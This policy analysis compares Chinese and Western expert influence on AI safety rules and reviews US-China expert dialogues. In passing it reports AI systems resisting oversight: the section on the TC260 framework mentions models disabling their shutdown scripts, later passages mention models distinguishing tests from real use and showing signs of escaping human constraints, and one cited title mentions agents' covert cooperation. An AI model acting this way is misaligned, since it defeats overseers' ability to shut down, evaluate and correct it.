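The Ministry of State Security has its own views on AI risk. In April 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, described military AI as an important front in great-power rivalry, MLex (2026) reported. In an earlier article for a CAC journal, he called online rumours the most prevalent hazard, according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*.

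Scholars of national security often treat AI as something the state needs more of. Zhu Qichao, a defence strategist, argued in *AI Empowerment of National Security* that technology was the key support for modernising the country's security system, and quoted Xi's call to develop AI and improve its supervision. A researcher at a think tank close to the security services gave AI safety more weight than Zhu did, calling it a key area of work for five years. Security institutes write much of their analysis only for officials, so their public articles are a poor guide to what they tell the ministry about loss of control.

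Lee also found little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that any group there favours restraint. The armed forces made the "intelligentization" of warfare a formal goal in 2019.

### September 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also warned that it would be very dangerous for everyone if China got ahead, and he wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to the country.

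On Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented this as a response to the calls for a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) made it clearer that Guo had been asked about an essay that also demanded limits on China.

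Guo's remark is weak evidence that Beijing considers the scientific warnings false, because a Chinese spokesman was unlikely to welcome any plan that kept the chip restrictions in place. On the same day, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which describes models that disable their shutdown scripts.

Chen Yixin's essay appeared on Sunday in a magazine linked to the CAC, only a day after Amodei's, so Chen can hardly have written it in reply. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) noted that Chen listed six kinds of risk, starting with political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generated media and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, and that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest.

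China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the rest of the essay. Chen warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack vital infrastructure. Chen also said that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, that some Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign chatbots, and that "some countries" limit technology exports. Neither China Daily's summary nor Lee's mentions loss of control.

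| Subject | Xue Lan, July | Chen Yixin, September | Foreign ministry, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest concern | Loss of control | Political security | Disruption of global governance |
| Where the danger comes from | People who misuse AI, and AI that improves itself | Hostile forces, spies, hackers, foreign technology limits | "Fear-mongering" and confrontation |
| Pace of development | Some in the industry are asking about a pause | Innovation drives development, security is the baseline | "Open and inclusive development" |
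| Remedies | Ultimate human control, advance preparation, work through the UN and WAICO | Party leadership, risk monitoring, new laws, Chinese chips | Joint action by all parties |

Although their main worries differ, Xue and Chen both fear malicious use, think regulation is falling behind the technology, and want the state to prepare for risks in advance. Chen proposed a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, which is close to what the safety experts have long requested. Chen also called for faster work on specific AI laws, covering research as well as products.

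However, most of the dangers Chen describes involve an enemy. An intelligence service knows how to look for spies, hackers and people who spread rumours. In the scenario that worries Xue most, a company could lose control of a model without any hostile act, and the company might well be Chinese. Chen's monitoring platform could help with that too, but only if somebody designs it to watch Chinese developers' models.

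Xue also shares the government's low expectations of Washington, saying in the interview that there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States on global governance at present. Lim (2026) concluded in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. An expert who publicly backed Amodei's plan would also have been supporting American chip restrictions, which helps explain why Xue's general warning was acceptable in July but a joint slowdown was not in September.

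Chinese leaders may also be more confident that they could stop a dangerous system. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo of the *New York Times* imagined Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. China's government could do this faster than most others, but it would first have to notice the problem and know which computers were running the model, including any abroad.

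### Are leaders listening?

The best evidence that the experts' influence is growing came two months later, on November 16, 2026, when *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published an article under the name Qing Yuan on the problems of global AI governance. The article says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter version on November 27.

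According to Thibodeau, Sheehan called the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. The article is explicitly about AI with goals of its own, so it goes further than Xi's mention of "loss of control" in July, which DigiChina doubted was about such goals. The article is hard to reconcile with Yang's view, printed in another party journal five months earlier, that AI is simply a tool.

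The concern is spreading beyond the usual safety specialists. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet filtering system, gave a talk in Beijing's terms of security rather than ethics on November 20, which Guangming Online reported. An AI doesn't need consciousness to be dangerous, Fang said. If its goal counts for more than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle. Fang proposed four limits:

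- AI may make plans, but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but not keep expanding its hold on them by itself.
- It may use tools, but not widen its own permissions.

The second and third resemble the red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024.

The *Qiushi* article warrants caution. Thibodeau notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. The survival warning is one sentence in a long article that also attacks "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. Still, an editor at the party's main journal had to judge the sentence acceptable, which makes it easier for scholars to repeat.

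Geopolitechs argued in September 2025 that academic debate had limited influence on policy, and noted that the government had become more cautious about issuing binding rules. The *Qiushi* article, Framework 3.0 and the opinions on AI agents came later, and suggest that the debate has had more influence than that on what officials discuss. They are much weaker evidence of influence on the law, since no Chinese rule requires a developer to pass a test for loss of control and the AI law is still unfinished. Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safeguards against loss of control had stagnated, which suggests that the experts' warnings had not yet changed much inside the companies either.

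A more cynical explanation is that safety talk mainly serves diplomacy. CnAISDA works mainly with foreigners, and Elmgren and colleagues concluded that frontier safety comes second to growth in China's diplomacy as well as at home. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that safety concerns had risen on Beijing's agenda but remained tied to geopolitical competition. The *Qiushi* article also fits this explanation, because it is about global governance and promotes WAICO.

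But diplomacy can't explain all of this concern. TC260 is writing technical standards for Chinese companies, and Chen Yixin published in a domestic cybersecurity magazine. The scientists have also been consistent for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found the views of three prominent researchers somewhat unclear in places, but described a developing interest in both present and future dangers. A government can also be sincere about a concern that it uses in diplomacy.

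In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industry, offers climate change as a precedent. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the problem themselves, with a turning point in the late 2000s. If they had cared only about energy security, they would not be trying so hard to move away from coal, which China has plenty of. Chan concludes that AI safety, too, has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

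The comparison is partly encouraging for the experts. Climate policy gave China large new industries in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, so both belief and economic interest favored it. Both also favor safety tests that make Chinese AI more reliable and easier to sell. But economic interest does not favor holding back a powerful model, and the experts have yet to persuade any ministry that could order this.

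## How does academic influence in China compare with that in Europe, Britain and the United States?

Western governments also ask outside experts for help with AI policy and adopt only some of their proposals. Experts in Brussels have had more documented control over the wording of rules than any Chinese academic has had over a binding AI rule. In Washington, the government's own AI specialists have little authority, and officials have kept secret their main framework for testing models.

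### Europe's lost red lines

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Companies and their lobby associations supplied 26 of them, and only four members were ethics experts, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*.

The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members objected to the term, and the group removed "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its ethics guidelines, published in April 2019.

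Academics pressed for another deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI that becomes independent of people. Two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote, which added that many members considered such risks unrealistic. A month later, the Beijing principles openly encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence.

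Several of the lost proposals returned in the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024:

| Subject | Guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A concern | Banned in many forms |
| Facial recognition | A concern | Police use in public limited, with exceptions |
| AI that conceals what it is | A concern | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons | A concern | Not covered, because the Act excludes military uses |
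| AI beyond human control | A footnote | Mentioned among the possible risks of the most capable models |

It is unclear how much of this came from the group. In June 2019 its members recommended a ban on mass scoring and a "risk-based approach" to regulation, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Both ideas are in the Act. But the Commission set out its plans for the law in a White Paper in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results, and members learned of it from the press. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf" and that their proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics had disappeared.

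EU lawmakers credited the group by name in a passage reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 27*, which recalls the group's seven ethical principles but describes them as non-binding. MIIT's compulsory ethics review uses most of the Chinese committee's basic requirements without naming the committee. The Chinese experts' vocabulary therefore gained more legal force in this case, though the European bans are much stronger than anything in the Chinese review.

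### A code with independent authors

The AI Act has only brief provisions on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, because lawmakers added the subject late. They left the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office first planned to write the code in private, but dropped that plan after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

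The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio. They started drafting in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants. The European Commission also invited the companies that build the models to separate workshops with the chairs.

The chairs published three drafts before the final text of July 10, 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) compares all four versions. The final text kept public summaries of companies' findings and requirements for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, though it exempts from evaluation models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. It dropped protection for whistleblowers, and companies have to give regulators a full report only when they release a model, which may be too late.

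Not every deletion was a concession to industry. The final text dropped the two risk tiers in earlier drafts, which companies could have used to treat lower-tier risks, such as large-scale discrimination, as optional. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the code must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. China has no comparable requirement for loss of control.

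Companies had better access than most participants. An investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that technology firms "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) said that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. Both accounts come from people who wanted a stricter code. But Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, also said that model providers had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

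The chairs responsible for safety seem to have regretted at least one of the losses. In a statement on the day of publication, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel and said they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that the Act's threshold for the strictest duties, which depends on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models rather than the 5 to 15 companies they had in mind.

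The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign.

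### Britain hires its experts

Britain has relied more on recruitment than on committees. In June 2023 the government put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce, two months after he warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

According to the chairs of the European code, the institute sends its own headhunters to California to meet candidates, pays technical specialists far more than government usually does, and hires them quickly. It has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and by September 2025 it had about 250 employees, according to Torchio and Goodger, whereas CnAISDA has no known staff.

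Britain has clearly accepted the idea that the state should be able to test the most advanced models itself, but it has not adopted binding rules. The Labour Party promised such rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, yet a year later the European chairs noted that the institute still had no regulation to enforce. The new government kept the institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, while testing for dangerous capabilities continued.

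Researchers who join the institute have direct access to ministers and unreleased models. They also become government employees, and in this respect they are more like CAICT's engineers than independent professors.

### California's second attempt

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment.

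The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, worked many of the recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29.

| Working group's proposal | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Openness about safety practices | Large developers must write, follow and publish a safety framework |
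| Reporting of incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection mainly for staff who work on serious risks, plus anonymous channels at large developers |
| Outside evaluation | Large developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but needn't hire any |
| Legal protection for researchers who test models independently | Nothing |

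The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that New York has a similar law and that seven other states have introduced similar bills, which gives the California experts some influence beyond their own state. But Wiener might have proposed much of SB 53 without them, since it resembles a weaker version of his first bill. The working group probably mattered more to Newsom, who needed a reason to sign SB 53 after vetoing the first bill a year earlier.

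Newsom also chose the experts. Li, who helped lead the group, had publicly opposed SB 1047, while Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had publicly supported it, were not among the leaders. Chinese officials choose advisers in much the same way, but in California the public could read what the advisers wrote before legislators voted.

### Washington

US federal policy on AI has changed abruptly. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft it, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risks. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

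The federal AI Safety Institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the government, according to the Asia Society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their models, but it can't stop a release or make them cooperate.

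CAISI's staff are also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, a company in dispute with the Defense Department. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

The office of the national cyber director played a major part in drafting the new order. Under it, intelligence and security agencies work with CAISI on a secret benchmark for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers whose models reach the threshold may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Safety researchers had long promoted early government testing, so part of their programme has survived. But companies don't have to take part, and the benchmark doesn't cover loss of control.

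In practice the government has used stronger pressure. It restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 through export controls, and OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). An October 2026 Lawfare article called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

Outside academics can hardly comment on the rules of this system because they can't read them. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its framework for evaluating models in August but did not publish it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. Washington has been more secretive about these rules than the CAC, which invites comments on its drafts.

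Company leaders have more prominent access to governments than academics do. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how executives of leading AI companies joined the heads of government at their table at the 2026 G7 summit in Évian. A single essay by Anthropic's chief executive could also start an international argument about slowing AI down.

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. The people who know how to test advanced models lack the power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power lack specialists. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are in fairly similar positions in this respect, despite their countries' different political systems.

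### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese and Western experts both contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*, which surveys the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Britain appointed Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

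Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain the process for the second edition. More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists review early chapters. A full draft then goes to three sets of reviewers:

- an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations
- 24 senior advisers, mostly leading academics
- companies and civil society groups

The writers decide what to do with the comments, and Bengio has final responsibility. They recommend no policies. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

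Chinese experts take part in the *International AI Safety Report* in three ways. Zeng Yi represents China on the advisory panel, according to the July 2025 list in the UK government's notice on the report. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are senior advisers to the second edition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belongs to the writing group, so she has the most direct role in the text. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition is Chinese.

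If Zeng thought the writers had overstated the evidence on loss of control, he could send them his objections, but neither he nor the Chinese government could veto the passage. If Zeng and the writers still disagreed, the writers could record his dissent in the report, under the procedures described in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice. The comments are not public, so outsiders can't tell what any of the Chinese reviewers changed.

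Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings at home. The 2026 edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and seven months later TC260 described the same problem in Framework 3.0. The report may have been one of TC260's sources, but by then many other researchers had published similar findings.

The list of countries on the 2026 panel still includes China but not the United States, although a US Commerce Department lawyer was on the panel in July 2025. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and MIT still helped write it.

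The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. It published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science can't currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm".

### Comparison by dimension

| Dimension | China | European Union | Britain | United States |
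|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to drafters | Committees, drafting groups, secret reports | Independent experts drafted the code; the Commission bypassed its expert group in 2020 | Researchers work inside government | Close in California; security agencies dominate in Washington |
| Freedom to oppose the government | Warnings about AI allowed, attacks on party rule not | High | High outside government | High, but officials can lose their posts |
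| Sources of money | Mostly the state | Universities, companies, campaign groups | The state, for the institute | Universities, foundations, companies, the state |
| Transparency of advice | Draft rules public, most advice secret | Drafts and names public, some meetings closed | Some research and test results public | California's report public, federal framework secret |
| Speed from idea to rule | Under eight months for chatbots; AI law unfinished after three years | Five years from guidelines to Act; ten months for the code | Institute within a year of ChatGPT; no binding rules by mid-2025 | Six months from California's draft report to law |
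| Exposure to a change of government | No elections, but ministries gain and lose power | A new Commission bypassed the previous one's group | Institute survived the 2024 election | Very high at federal level |

China has acted faster on some AI risks but not on all of them, contrary to a common claim. The CAC regulated chatbots before anyone else in the table, but California passed a binding law on catastrophic AI risk while TC260's frameworks were still voluntary. Europe is often slow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found that late technical standards were a key reason the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were delayed.

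### Do Chinese experts have closer access?

Chinese experts have more regular ways of reaching top leaders than Western experts do. Few Western professors can send a memo that might come back with the head of state's comments, and Xue Lan's combination of posts would be unusual in Brussels. The European Commission's treatment of its expert group in 2020 also supports this claim.

But experts can have access to leaders without controlling the text of a policy. The chairs of the European code wrote successive drafts of a document that companies use to comply with binding law. In China, the clearest cases of experts writing a whole text are the nonbinding ethics principles and the unadopted drafts of an AI law. British researchers also have closer access to unreleased models than Chinese academics are known to have.

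This comparison is less certain because the CAC does not always name its drafting groups. If it did, as the European Commission did with its chairs, the European experts' lead could shrink considerably.

### Are Western experts more independent?

Metzinger told a European Parliament audience in March 2019 that the coming guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" (slides in Metzinger 2019). In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, attacked the next set of recommendations. No member of Xue's committee is known to have criticised its work like this.

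Experts who are independent of the government can still depend on companies. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reported that Access Now received money from technology firms, though the organisation had still pushed for red lines. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. American think tanks depend on donors with their own views on AI, and most people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for a company that builds one.

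On the government side, Burns's removal is the clearest counterexample to the claim. A Chinese appointee with links to a company in dispute with the military would probably be no safer, but Burns lost the job in a country where people expect more tolerance. Chinese scholars can also disagree with particular decisions, as Zhang Linghan did when the State Council dropped the AI law from its plan.

Western experts have a large advantage after a defeat because they can take the argument to someone else. Metzinger's red lines failed in a committee in 2019, but campaigners and members of the European Parliament could still fight for similar bans in the AI Act. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but its supporters got a weaker law a year later. A Chinese scholar whose proposal fails at one ministry can try another, but has no opposition party to turn to and can't campaign against the officials who rejected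 it.

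## What can unofficial talks with Chinese experts achieve on frontier risk?

Chinese and American experts have met regularly since 2019 to discuss the dangers of AI, including during two years when their governments held no official talks on it. They have compared definitions and proposed rules, and some of their proposals resemble what the two governments later announced, though there is no public proof that the experts caused those announcements. The talks are probably most useful for drafting what officials need but have no time to write, such as a procedure for warning the other country about an AI accident.

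Diplomats call unofficial talks Track II dialogues and official talks Track I. In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials also take part in a private capacity.

### Fourteen rounds of talks

The dialogue between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution began in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it, and the teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They met online during the pandemic.

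Recent rounds have brought together 30 to just over 40 people, mainly former officials and specialists. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) reports that Fu Ying and Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, spoke in Munich in February 2025. Da Wei, the director of CISS, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, spoke in Dubai that November.

Much of the work is defining terms, which is slow. Early on, the participants struggled to understand each other's views because they had no shared definitions of key AI terms, according to Brookings (2025). An American who says "safety" and a Chinese colleague who says *anquan*, for example, may be talking about different dangers. The participants published a glossary in August 2024. In Munich six months later, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side wrote its own definition of nine of them, according to CISS's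 *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The agenda has since moved closer to frontier risk. In Dubai, the experts used specific scenarios to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers and what to do about each, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). They also compared their understanding of "loss of control". They returned to both subjects in Munich in February 2026. There they also discussed misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, AI's effects on nuclear and biological security, and ways of aligning AI systems to prevent loss of control (CISS, 2026).

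Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has taken part in the talks from the start, described the progress as "very jagged" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026). Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then one achieves a lot. David Edelman, another American participant, said that the experts explore ideas rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability". Officials can later take up a proposal or ignore it without explaining why.

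One of the dialogue's strengths is that it has kept going. CISS counted nine rounds by February 2024 and another five over the next two years. The two governments held one official AI meeting in that time, in Geneva in May 2024. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) also lists four rounds of talks with European experts, which CISS ran with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025. These talks give Chinese experts another audience when relations with Washington are bad.

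### Did the experts cause the 2024 nuclear statement?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

Brookings, which took part in the dialogue, claims agreement on human control of nuclear decisions as one of the dialogue's contributions. The claim is plausible because the experts had been meeting for five years and CISS had published an interim report on their points of consensus in April 2024. But no official has said publicly that the sentence came from the experts, and the phrase "human control" is too common to trace to them.

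Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that each government already wanted to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons. Officials negotiated when and where to announce that position, and neither side gave anything up. If that is right, the experts didn't change anyone's nuclear policy. They may still have shown officials that the other side would accept such a statement, which is useful to know before a summit.

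The statement is also narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the use of AI in the systems that warn, inform and connect commanders, as RSIS, a research school in Singapore, pointed out. A president could make the final decision while relying on an AI system that had misread the radar. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace institute, had to use technical and media reports for its February 2026 survey of China, India and the United States because official positions were unclear.

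Chinese participants want to build on the statement. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao of CISS suggested asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle and extending it to other strategic weapons. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, and proposed breaking the decision process into steps to identify where AI would be dangerous. He suggested that Track II experts begin by defining which other weapons the principle should cover.

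### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety instead bring together leading scientists, who sign public statements. The first three statements came from meetings at Ditchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed red-line statements alongside Western scientists, according to the Asia Society. Guest and Williams noted that some signatories of the Beijing statement came from companies.

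The Beijing red lines covered self-replication, power-seeking, deception, serious cyberattacks that an AI system carries out by itself, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Because the statement and its signatories' names are public, outsiders can compare the statement with later official documents, such as TC260's frameworks. They can't do that with most of what the CISS and Brookings teams discuss.

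Some Chinese experts have also spoken directly to American politicians. On April 30, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI, with Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. According to a transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue said that international efforts were too fragmented, and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He asked China and the United States to work together on safety standards, safety technology and "protocols for emergencies".

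Two weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of these talks to Anthropic's announcement on April 7 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Both governments had reason to fear such a model in the hands of criminals. This explanation is more convincing than a link to the earlier event, because Sanders is one of Trump's fiercest opponents and an unlikely channel to the White House.

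### What the experts proposed and what governments agreed

In September 2026 two members of the CISS and Brookings dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They worried that an AI system might interfere with nuclear command networks or start a cyberattack, leaving the affected country minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the action. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarised the proposals.

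Sisson wanted to allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, each country could use the phrase for a different degree of machine autonomy.

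Official talks were already planned. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US had not issued a matching statement as of June.

On September 25, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Despite years of expert work on shared vocabulary, the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*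 (2026).

On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Ten days later he announced the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

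| Subject | Sisson and Jiang | Governments by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | AI never decides to use them or attacks command systems by itself | The 2024 statement, plus Bessent's account of a broader promise |
| Cyberattacks | Only humans start AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command or vital infrastructure | No specific public commitment |
| "Meaningful human control" | Shared definition | No public definition |
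| Incidents | Dedicated military hotline | General channel for AI incidents; separate work on military communications |
| Tests before release | Outside their proposals | On the agenda |

The hotline is the closest match, but it is weak evidence that Sisson and Jiang influenced the governments. They published only about two weeks before the announcement, and others had long suggested something similar. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, June 2024) used Cold War precedents to argue for a hotline. Xiao Qian of CISS called for better communication about major AI incidents before Trump's May visit. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asked for an "AI red phone" in September. Officials could have taken the idea from many others, including their own staff.

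The experts went further than the governments on cyberattacks and definitions. These are harder for governments to agree on, because defining human control precisely would limit how far they could automate their own forces.

### Whom should organisers invite?

The 2024 Geneva meeting is a good example of what to avoid. Hass called it "shambolic" and said that the two sides arrived with different expectations. MacCarthy and Schonander say the conversation drifted towards politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society thinks that both teams had too few technical specialists. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* complicates both accounts, since it lists the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology as supporting agencies on the Chinese side, although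 this doesn't show that they sent anyone who had tested a model.

Track II talks have had a similar problem. According to a June 2024 commentary on China-US Focus, a site for Chinese and American writers, most participants in AI dialogues came from foreign policy and the military, and few were technical experts or people from industry. Such a group can discuss deterrence but may have no one who can judge whether a proposed test would work.

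Inviting only scientists would create a different problem, because a body like Shanghai AI Laboratory can test whether a model copies itself but can't order a company to fix the model. The foreign ministry can negotiate, but it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the CAC, MIIT or the military. Organisers should try to invite both people who know how to test models and people who can reach the agency that would have to act.

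Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT both help lead TC260's AI safety group, so either could explain a test result to the people who write Chinese standards. Xue Lan's institute is a better route to the foreign ministry. CnAISDA could help organisers find the right person, as long as they don't treat it as an agency with powers of its own. The Asia Society planned to watch whether Beijing included Zeng Yi in its official team, as a sign of how the Chinese government would approach the dialogue.

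The American side needs the same care. According to the Asia Society, US officials, including the model testers at CAISI, have not yet engaged seriously with China's safety researchers. Bessent, who leads the official talks, has a small staff, and his department has little experience with AI. A Chinese expert might convince a few professors in Boston without reaching anyone who works for Bessent.

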